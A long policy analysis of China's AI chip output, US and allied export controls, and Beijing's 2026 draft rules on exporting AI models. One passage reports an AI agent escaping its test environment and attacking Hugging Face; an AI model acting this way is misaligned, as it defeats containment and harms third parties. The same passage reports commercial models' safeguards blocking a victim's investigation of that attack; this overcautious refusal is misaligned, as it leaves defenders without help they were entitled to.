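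The schedule has slipped before. CXMT aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not placed orders for mass production by the spring, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November. Huawei sells accelerators with what it calls its own HBM but has not said who makes it.

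Until now Huawei has relied on stockpiles of foreign memory and chip dies. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. According to Epoch AI, Huawei also got about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through the Chinese designer Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. SemiAnalysis put the stock of TSMC-made dies at more than 2.9 million, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI expects both stocks to run out in 2026.

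### Packaging and assembly

China is stronger in packaging. Foreign chip companies have sent this work to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and US export controls don't cover many of the tools. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, got 45% of its sales from China by the end of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of that year.

AI chips are still difficult to package, because each package combines several large dies with many memory stacks, and one failure wastes all of them. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend packages worked in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, making 100,000 finished chips uses up the dies and memory for 125,000.

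Huawei's plans depend more each year on packaging, because SMIC can't make its transistors much denser. Huawei intends to stack two layers of processor on top of each other, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. It also has to assemble clusters of thousands of chips, and Nvidia had trouble assembling racks of just 72.

### How much will China make in 2026?

Epoch AI reached its estimate of 1.5 million Ascends by working out how much memory each source could supply and which Huawei chip could use it. The last column below applies Epoch AI's conversion, which divides a chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed (16-bit for the 910C) by that of Nvidia's H100.

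| Chip | Units | Probable source of memory | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory of a slower type than HBM | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The total is about 870,000, close to Epoch AI's published figure of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with about 4% of the computing power. Even at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

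The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic now that Downing and Reuters have described CXMT's delays. Without those chips, the total would be about 14% lower. The smuggling figures are guesses based on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative.

Other estimates differ, but none comes near Nvidia's output:

- In 2025 people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that it would make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 accelerators.
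- The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million.
- IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of the year. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million, which is possible with the 950DT arriving, but steep.

The IDC count makes Bloomberg's ceiling look too low, unless many of the chips were older single-die models. Official estimates have also been low. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch AI now estimates it made 800,000.

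The other Chinese designers add little computing power. If all 140,000 accelerators that Alibaba shipped in the first half were 810Es, they had the computing power of about 17,000 H100s. Baidu's 80,000, if all were P800s, had that of 28,000. If Cambricon's and Hygon's chips match the P800, the four companies together add the equivalent of around 200,000 H100s a year. That would bring China's total to about 1.1 million, or nearly 5% of Nvidia's.

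Counting memory bandwidth instead gives almost the same result. Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the combined bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, a little over 5% of Nvidia's total.

A few per cent of Nvidia's output is still enough for several frontier training runs, since training a model on 50,000 of the 950DTs would take about a sixth of the year's supply. But China can't make enough chips to train and serve models on the American scale. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so if most of the 879,000 chips that BIS licensed for sale to China were H200s, the licences covered as much computing power as Huawei's whole production in 2026.

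Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chip output to grow little over the next two years if the company has to rely on Chinese HBM alone. Huawei would then make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. In an optimistic case for 2030, with China's HBM capacity up 18-fold, Huawei makes 12–18 million. Nvidia should make several times that many in 2028. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore warns in Ang (2026), *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready*, against underestimating how fast Chinese companies catch up. The memory maker CXMT won't lack capital, since it raised money on the Shanghai stock exchange in July and ended the week worth $523 billion.

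### The controls on equipment, memory and foundries

Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to supply tools, parts or engineers to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023. The Dutch rules now require a licence for the DUV machines best suited to multipatterning, but SMIC had already bought many of them. Allied governments mostly restrict particular machines, while Washington also restricts sales to particular factories, so ASML can sometimes sell a machine to a Chinese plant that American toolmakers may not supply.

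The HBM controls date from December 2024 and cover every generation then in production. They also apply to memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea, because their factories use American technology. HBM already mounted beside a processor falls under the chip rules instead, so fast memory could enter China as part of the H20.

The US government also controls what foreign foundries make for Chinese designers. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, after the government extended its rules to foreign factories that use American tools. In 2022 the government applied the same approach to any chip bound for China that exceeds its performance limits. Dies made by TSMC turned up in Huawei accelerators in 2024, so in January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that any processor made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. A Chinese designer can rebut the presumption if an approved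 packaging company certifies that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

The easier review that BIS gives the H200 doesn't help a chip designed for one Chinese lab, because it ties shipments to China to sales in America, where such a chip has no customers.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a US bill, would close the gap between American and allied export rules for chipmaking equipment. FDD Action, which supports the bill, summarizes it in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Japan, the Netherlands and other countries would get 150 days to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. If they missed the deadline, BIS would have to claim jurisdiction over all their chipmaking tools that contain American technology. The bill covers components as well as machines, so it could also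 restrict the spare parts that keep SMIC's existing equipment running.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). In July lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on finished chips, and Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

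On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the defence bill included all three bills and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The MATCH Act was not yet law on that date. Last year Nvidia's lobbying, with White House support, got a similar chip measure removed from the defence bill. This year Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, approved the three bills before questioning Jensen Huang in public.

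A 150-day deadline starting in late December would expire in May 2027. China may have a partial substitute by then. The Information reported in July that an unnamed Chinese company had begun making an immersion DUV machine, the type SMIC uses for multipatterning. Nobody has shown publicly that it can run in a 7-nanometre factory.

### What a newcomer such as DeepSeek faces

DeepSeek has not named a foundry for its inference chip. If TSMC or Samsung made it, the chip would have to stay below US performance limits, as would ByteDance's chip if Samsung made it. DeepSeek's chip would then be about as powerful as the H20, which is enough for decode if the memory is fast. But Washington could block its sale, as it did with the H20 in 2025.

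The wafers for DeepSeek's chips would be a small order for SMIC. If DeepSeek wanted 100,000 chips, each with one 800-square-millimetre die, it would need about 5,300 wafers at 30% yield or 2,600 at 60%. Over a year, 5,300 wafers is about 440 a month, less than 1% of the capacity SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026. Whether SMIC would put DeepSeek ahead of other chip designers in the queue is a commercial and political decision.

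Memory would be harder to find. Epoch AI assumes that in 2026 Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, whose output is a tenth of CXMT's. If that is enough for 240,000 of Huawei's chips, the rest of CXMT's HBM would supply only about 70,000 similar chips for Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and everyone else combined, which is fewer than DeepSeek alone would want.

The supply of HBM should be much larger by the time DeepSeek has a chip to sell or install. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to more than triple the wafers it devotes to HBM between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of the supply to fall to 65%. Together, these changes would leave other designers with nearly five times as much HBM as now, even without better yields.

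DeepSeek could also do what Huawei apparently did with the 950PR and use a slower type of memory that CXMT already makes in volume. Such a chip would suit only prefill, so DeepSeek would still need Huawei's 950DT or Nvidia's chips for decode.

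## Why did Beijing begin to discuss limits on foreign access?

Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access around June 2026, after two events alarmed them. Meta had bought Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, which showed how easily Chinese technology could leave the country through the sale of a company. Then Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusual skill at breaking into software, and officials feared that Washington would use it against Chinese systems. They found it harder to decide what to do about open-weight models, which Xi Jinping was publicly encouraging at the time.

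### The July talks

Reuters reported the talks on 7 July, citing three people whom it did not name. They said the Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, also attended. None of the companies or agencies responded to Reuters. The sources did not all vouch for every detail, according to the version in The Straits Times:

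| What Reuters reported | Sources |
|---|---|
| The talks covered overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Three |
| Limits could apply to both closed and more open models | Two |
| Leaking or stealing AI technology could become an offence under the national security law | One |
| New rules could restrict who may fund Chinese AI start-ups | One |
| Officials were still discussing the scope, and limits might cover only future models | Two |

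The two most striking proposals, on theft and on funding, therefore come from one person. Reuters could not find out how the limits would work, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

The choice of ministry hinted at how Beijing might limit access. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said in a July podcast that the commerce ministry already ran two lists it could use. One covers dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, and China licenses its rare-earth exports through it. The other is the technology export catalogue, which Beijing had used to stop an unapproved transfer of TikTok's technology. Schaefer guessed that foreigners would be able to use a new model online at once but would have to wait for a security review before downloading its weights. In October the ministry chose the technology export catalogue.

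On 21 July the Financial Times, citing two people involved in the discussions, reported that they also covered training data and chip designs (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026)). The ministry had asked the same three companies whether and how to limit foreign downloads of model weights, according to Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West’s access* (2026). It had also asked about stopping foreign chipmakers such as TSMC from manufacturing chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. Such a ban would have ended ByteDance's reported plan to have Samsung make its inference chip, and sent another large customer to SMIC.

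### The sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, and it became famous in spring 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, planning to build the agent into its own products. According to 荣, Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks of the news.

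The NDRC led the investigation with the commerce ministry. Index.vn's *China to tighten inbound US investment into domestic tech firms* cites a Financial Times report that the co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, were not allowed to leave China. In April 2026 the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

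By the time of the sale, Manus was a Singaporean company with an American buyer. Beijing was therefore claiming authority over a deal between two foreign companies because the technology came from China. Officials saw the sale as "conspiratorial", according to *Beijing's blunt message to its tech sector*, a Financial Times comment piece. The piece predicted that the order would discourage "Singapore-washing", in which a Chinese company moves its headquarters offshore to avoid American restrictions.

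Schaefer thinks the deal changed how regulators saw technology exports. China had spent decades trying to bring in foreign technology, and its officials had rarely needed a way to keep Chinese technology from leaving. Trivium told its clients at the time to expect Beijing to give itself more ways to say no.

### Money, people and deals abroad

Beijing then tightened control over the other ways technology can leave. In April Bloomberg reported that regulators had told several private companies, including Moonshot AI and ByteDance, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it (LatestLY's *China to Restrict US Investment in Domestic Technology Firms*). The funding limits that one Reuters source described in July would therefore have formalised what regulators were reportedly already doing. Such restrictions hurt some labs more than others. Chinese companies led DeepSeek's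 latest round, but American money has long been important to Chinese start-ups, and the Manus order makes it harder for early foreign investors to sell their stakes.

Bloomberg also reported on 26 May, citing people familiar with the matter, that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026)). The restriction would fit the reported treatment of the Manus founders, but no government document confirms it.

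The State Council, China's cabinet, announced the outbound investment rules in early June, and they took effect on 1 July. Companies need approval before they export restricted goods, technologies, services or related data, and the authorities can unwind a foreign deal after completion if they decide it threatens national security (The Nation Thailand). 荣 describes the rules as governing what companies do with their people and shares, while the export catalogue defines which technologies matter.

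None of these measures affected open weights. Meta had to buy Manus to get its technology, but it could download Alibaba's or Moonshot's best open model for free. Officials who wanted to keep frontier technology in China had to decide whether to allow such downloads.

### Mythos, Fable and the American order

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 and initially gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. The model had found vulnerabilities that had gone unnoticed for years, including in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 9 June the company launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that made it suitable for general use.

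Later that month the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from accessing either model. Washington was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries would misuse American AI. The order covered foreigners in the United States but not Americans abroad, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking connections from other countries. It could not tell which users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone.

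By 7 July Washington had lifted its controls on Fable, after Anthropic added safeguards, so the launch, the order, the shutdown and the reversal all took place within a month. Mythos came back only for some "trusted" American organisations. The order was one of several American moves on AI and security in June. Trump also signed an executive order on frontier AI and a memorandum on AI in national security, and Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying its models on an industrial scale by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers (植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026)).

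Two of the Reuters sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos. Zhou sells security software to the Chinese government, so the alarm benefits his business, but state media voiced it too.

Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) argues that Beijing had watched Washington control who could use Mythos and wanted the same ability. This may be only part of the explanation. The talks began around early June, possibly before the American order, which came after 9 June. Officials had also been worried about Mythos itself since the spring.

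### The roundtable at the Supreme People's Court

Reuters found a hint of what the limits might look like in a discussion among legal experts in May. The Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court had convened a roundtable on open-source AI, and an official court journal published a summary. Reuters presented a three-tier scheme as the participants' proposal. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, attribute it to one speaker, Chen Bing of Nankai University:

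- For basic, general-purpose open-source technology, the developer would only file a notice with the regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay unpublished, or the developer could release it only within a strictly controlled circle.

The scheme would have left most open models alone. Flagships such as Kimi K3 would have been harder to classify, because a regulator could plausibly put them in either of the upper tiers.

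Chen's proposal had no legal force, and the Supreme People's Court did not adopt it. On 7 September, the court issued guidance on AI disputes that told judges to be more lenient with open-source developers. Someone who gives away code modules for AI software and explains their functions and risks may escape liability if another person uses them to infringe a right (第一财经's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026)). The guidance concerns intellectual property lawsuits, so it doesn't settle what the commerce ministry may forbid.

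Support for tiers extended well beyond the roundtable. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led scholars in drafting a model AI law, and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law had both argued for the idea. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the 2025 revision of China's national AI safety framework gave more attention to the risks of open-source models. By late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining tiers to a general audience.

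### The security argument

The argument for restricting open weights starts from the fact that nobody can recall them. Gu Lingyun of Peking University told the May roundtable that once people have modified the weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went.

Huang Li, another legal scholar, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or could help find weaknesses in computer systems. The second test could cover many models, because a model that is good at programming is usually also good at finding bugs.

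Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on the Qwen language models, answered some of these arguments on 3 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, while the October draft was open for comment. He agreed that open models carry extra risks, since outsiders can strip out the safety training, but rejected sorting models into tiers by ability, according to China Youth Daily's *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (2026). He said today's tests probably underestimate what a model can do, and better training methods may unlock abilities years after its release. He preferred laws and industry rules on how people use models.

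Liu's premise is plausible, but it supports the other side at least as well. If a model may become more dangerous after release and nobody can recall it, a cautious regulator has a reason to set the threshold lower.

Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, conceded that open source may worsen the safety problems AI causes, though he said closed models are risky too. He said DeepSeek was studying ways to limit some of its models' abilities (光明网's *人工智能乌镇对话：开源的价值之问、治理之道和普惠之愿* (2026)). A month later, the company published the policy that requires extra approval before it releases the weights of its strongest models.

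Open models can also help defenders. In July an OpenAI agent under test broke out of its environment and attacked Hugging Face, the site where most open models are published. By Schaefer's account, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

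### Technology as an asset to keep or to spread

Zhou Hongyi's statements show how the debate shifted. In March 2025 he praised DeepSeek's open-source strategy for helping turn China from a follower in AI into a leader, according to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*. A year later he was calling for a Chinese Mythos, a model its owner would be unlikely to release openly. The two positions are compatible, because a country gains more from sharing its models while it is catching up than once it has a model worth protecting.

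Other scholars think China is still catching up and should keep sharing its models. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei's *从代码开源到权重开放* (2026) presents open weights as a way around American chip controls. Developers worldwide improve a published model at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which suggests that this help is valuable.

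Zhang, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, also sees openness as a source of influence. He says countries that build on Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". He also supports tiered regulation, so the scholars do not divide neatly into open and closed camps.

Sovereignty is also an argument for both sides. Gu Lingyun, who worried about losing track of the files, described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. But a Chinese ministry or bank that holds a model's weights can run it offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut off its access. Anthropic customers abruptly lost access in June.

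### Business and prestige

Companies gain customers from open weights but lose some control over how to charge them. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company kept its flagship closed in 2024 and switched to open weights after DeepSeek's R1 made open models famous. Z.ai could give away the weights and still sell API access. He said it also had little choice in the United States, where "people just don't accept your API" if you are a Chinese company.

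Alibaba has a large cloud business and less need for publicity than Moonshot or Z.ai. Chinese media described a dispute there in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish all the weights and managers who cared more about API revenue. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, told the Wuzhen conference in November that only open source could bring AI into wide use (新华网's *以开源之钥 启互联新篇* (2026)). Less than two weeks later Alibaba released Qwen4-Max as a closed model. A government limit on publishing flagship weights would therefore hurt Alibaba less than the other two, although all three have published them.

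At Wuzhen, Gao Xi gave a reason for openness unrelated to revenue. DeepSeek wants artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human abilities, to arrive as soon as possible, Gao Xi said, and blocking a rival from using a discovery would also delay its arrival. Feng Wen, MiniMax's chief architect, said the commercial rivalry between labs is now over whose models the most people can use and modify (浙江日报's *三问AI开放共生* (2026)).

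Open models bring the Chinese state prestige. In August, CCTV devoted an edition of *Focus Report*, one of its best-known current-affairs programmes, to them. The programme said Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the largest open platform, more than American ones (千龙网's *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026)). Wang Yuanfeng argued in the 环球网 opinion pages that American companies keep their models closed to win alone, while China shares. A ban on open releases would contradict that message just as Beijing takes it to developing countries. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* warned that curbs could undermine Beijing's pitch to poorer countries.

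### What Xi said, and what Beijing allowed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, nine days after the Reuters report. Within a day the model had overtaken Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for building web interfaces, the first Chinese model to do so. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for more open-source development and described the moment as a "rare, historic opportunity". But he also warned about AI in the speech, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

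Analysts disagree about how to read the speech. Schaefer notes that Chinese leaders often list principles in order of priority and that Xi put openness first, so she expects Beijing to keep supporting open source under tighter safeguards. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives more weight to Xi's second principle, security and control. He argues that Chinese policy habitually insists on both development and security, and that the government had not yet decided how to balance them in this case.

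The releases are better evidence of Beijing's views than the speech. Moonshot published K3's full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, while the commerce ministry was reportedly asking companies about limiting such downloads. Webster, a researcher at Stanford, reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release and therefore did not consider the risk unacceptable. One possible reason, which a senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang, is that few people have enough computing power to do serious harm with a model of that size, and the United States, which has plenty, already has better models.

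Webster adds that a country a few months behind can let the leader run into trouble first. If an American model causes a disaster, Chinese officials may have time to block the release of the next comparable Chinese model. That depends on Chinese models remaining behind, and on officials recognising the danger before a lab uploads the weights.

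## What would the October 2026 draft restrict?

The draft would require Chinese companies to get a licence before exporting their largest or best AI models. They would also need one to export advanced agent systems, AI chip designs and the technology behind very large computing clusters. It would ban a few exports outright, including any model trained on China's most sensitive data. People abroad could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs, and models already published would stay free to copy. The government had not adopted the draft by early December 2026, but since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting anything it covers.

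### Announcement No. 48

The legal text is Announcement No. 48, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, issued it with the science ministry under the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology. Article 20 of the law lets MOFCOM, working with other departments, publish a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. The ministries have revised this catalogue several times since 2001, and the spokesperson who explained the draft to 谢 and 黄 called the latest revision routine.

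The draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. Each entry's code ends in J for prohibited (禁止, *jinzhi*) or X for restricted (限制, *xianzhi*).

Nobody may export a prohibited technology. Under the regulations, the exporter of a restricted one needs the ministry's agreement in principle before it negotiates seriously with a foreign customer, then a licence after the parties sign a contract. The ministry has 30 working days for the first decision alone. A restriction therefore slows a deal and lets the ministry block it.

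Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026, around the time of the talks that Reuters reported in July. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from the CCTV commentary account, relies partly on Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions. They said that the technical thresholds for AI changed repeatedly over several months to keep up with the industry, and that the ministry adopted many of the companies' suggestions. They now want clearer instructions on how to apply the rules, a request that is more informative than their praise because people who helped with a draft are likely to speak well of it.

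The public could comment until 15 November on the scope, the thresholds and the proposed exemptions. The ministry took almost a year to finish the revision it proposed in December 2022 and about six months to finish the one it proposed in January 2025. At a similar pace, the AI items would take effect between the spring and autumn of 2027, possibly with different thresholds.

### Registration, the part already in force

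Registration began on the day of the announcement and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. The ministry's spokesperson said its purpose was to show officials what technology companies want to export and to guard against potential risks. An exporter has to register on the ministry's online system before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent;
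- licenses technology held in China for use abroad;
- lets a foreign party become the owner or actual controller of technology held in China;
- makes any other kind of transfer that the ministry specifies by notice.

The duty also covers exports that a company has started but not finished, a point Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy, stressed, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). In the same summary, Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, noted that registration covers cross-border investments and company sales as well as ordinary technology deals. The third item on the list brings these in. A foreign takeover of a Chinese start-up would count even if nobody sent any files abroad, so Manus would probably have had to register when it moved to Singapore.

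The registration form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value of the deal. The announcement includes no approval step or waiting period, so registration gives the ministry advance notice of an export but no power to refuse it. The state has other ways to stop a deal, such as the foreign-investment review that undid the Manus sale.

According to the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 23 October and had then published models openly and licensed them abroad. Token Runner reports that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Neither report names the models. The evidence is stronger for MiniMax, because a listed company is answerable for what it tells the exchange, while the only evidence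 for DeepSeek's registration is Yuyuan Tantian's report.

The announcement does not make clear whether the form applies to open releases. A company could have argued that it does not, because an open release has no particular recipient or destination. The two registrations indicate that MiniMax treated publishing weights as an export, presumably because an open licence lets people abroad use the technology. MiniMax finished the paperwork within a week.

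Registration has not stopped large open releases either. In November Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) describes as the world's largest open model, so it must be well above the draft's size limit. People's Daily, the Communist Party's own newspaper, praised the release six days after the comment period closed. The next such release should be MiniMax's M4, whose weights are due around the end of the year.

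### The tests for large models

Two of the tests concern training data. The draft would prohibit exporting "large models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service", in Token Runner's translation, and would restrict models trained on "important data". Both terms come from the Data Security Law of 2021. Core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests. Important data, one level below, is information whose leak could directly endanger security, economic stability or public health. A model trained on a national database of patient records might fall under the second test. Neither test depends on the number of parameters, so even a small model could be covered.

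The other tests concern scale and ability. The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of them, as 荣 sets them out:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its ability is at a "globally leading level", meaning the top ten.

The US Diffusion Framework used the same 10^26 figure for the weights of closed models. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens at roughly 250 billion operations each, or 3.7 × 10^24 in all, so reaching the threshold would take about 27 times as much computation. A cluster of 50,000 H200s running at 35% of its theoretical speed would need 67 days to do that much. Chinese labs are short of chips, so they will usually reach one of the other thresholds first.

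Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) includes the 2-trillion-parameter limit in its headline summary. Anyone can check whether an open model exceeds the limit by counting its published weights, but a lab can avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which might be just as good. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the limit, so the draft would cover it only because of its top-ten ranking.

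The phrase "core technology" probably covers more than the weights. A lab that publishes a model rarely publishes the training data or all the code and methods it used. If Moonshot sold a foreign company its unpublished method for training K3, having already released the weights would not obviously exempt the sale.

### Agents, hacking tools, chips and clusters

The table combines the thresholds that 荣 and Token Runner give with the ministry's descriptions. A dash means the ministry's explanation of the draft gives no figure.

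| Technology | Threshold | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that plan | Split a job into 20 or more subtasks with 80% accuracy, and complete 90% of the subtasks | Licence |
| Agents that work together | 60 or more at once, taking at most twice as long as one agent, with 85% consistency | Licence |
| Agents that use tools | 200 or more outside tools, chosen correctly 90% of the time, with 90% success when combining three or more | Licence |
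| Real-time decision systems | 20 steps of planning or 10 agents at once; reaction within 200 milliseconds while controlling 10 or more units; better than 90% of humans at standard games | Licence |
| Agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | The agent thresholds above | Ban |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | – | Ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | – | Licence |
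| Design of AI processors, flash and memory chips | Made at 14 nanometres or below, with features such as floating-point arithmetic or advanced packaging | Licence |
| Clusters | Links, fault tolerance, communication scheduling and mixing of chip types, for more than 10,000 accelerators | Licence |

The threshold for planning agents is easier to meet than it seems. If an agent completes each subtask 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes a 20-step job without a mistake only 12% of the time. 荣 thinks the office and coding agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are the most likely to meet one of the three agent thresholds, and they would need a licence if the companies installed them abroad.

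The item covers a real-time system only if it meets all the conditions. 荣 thinks this item is aimed at military uses, but it could also cover the game-playing AI that Tencent, NetEase and others have built for *Honor of Kings* and *StarCraft II*. If it did, the companies could still sell their games abroad, but they would need a licence for the decision engine behind the computer players.

An AI agent's intended use would determine whether exporting it requires a licence or is banned. The ban would cover agents "specially or mainly" used in sensitive settings, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Alibaba would need a licence to export an agent for ordinary office work, but could not export a similar one built for a Chinese power grid.

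The spokesperson justified the ban on malicious-code technology by saying the technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, military systems and government networks, or to get past national defences. Anthropic's Mythos had raised the same fears in Beijing in the spring. The item on vulnerability discovery is harder to apply, because ordinary programming models can do it too, including some far smaller than 2 trillion parameters. If the item covers these models, it would restrict many that the size test leaves out. If it covers only specialised tools, a lab could export a capable hacking model by calling it a programming model.

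The draft would restrict chip technology at 14 nanometres or below, which covers every accelerator that a Chinese lab would want today. Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, Cambricon, the car-chip maker Horizon Robotics and the memory maker CXMT could no longer freely sell their designs or the rights to them. Rong thinks the main aim is to stop foreign companies from getting the designs through joint ventures. The ministry's spokesperson says the controls do not cover products made with a listed technology, which would include finished chips.

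This distinction is less clear for clusters. Three of the 4,096-chip machines that Huawei plans to sell next year would together pass the 10,000 mark, and under the spokesperson's rule Huawei could sell them abroad as products. But 荣 says a Chinese company would need a licence to export a complete plan for a data centre of that size, with its hardware and software, to the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to hand over the source code of its cluster-management software. A customer who buys 12,000 accelerators normally wants the software that keeps them working together, so many large sales would probably involve both.

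### What stays free, and what gets an automatic licence

The ministry listed four ways of offering a restricted model abroad that it would not control: API access, apps and web pages, software services, and "lightweight" copies that run on the user's own device, such as a phone. It also left out technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. A second group of exports would need a licence but would get it automatically:

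- new open releases of AI technology;
- computing centres abroad that a Chinese company builds and runs itself;
- restricted models on a company's own cloud abroad, where the ministry considers the risk manageable;
- chip designs sent to a factory abroad;
- joint research that uses resources abroad;
- work on international standards.

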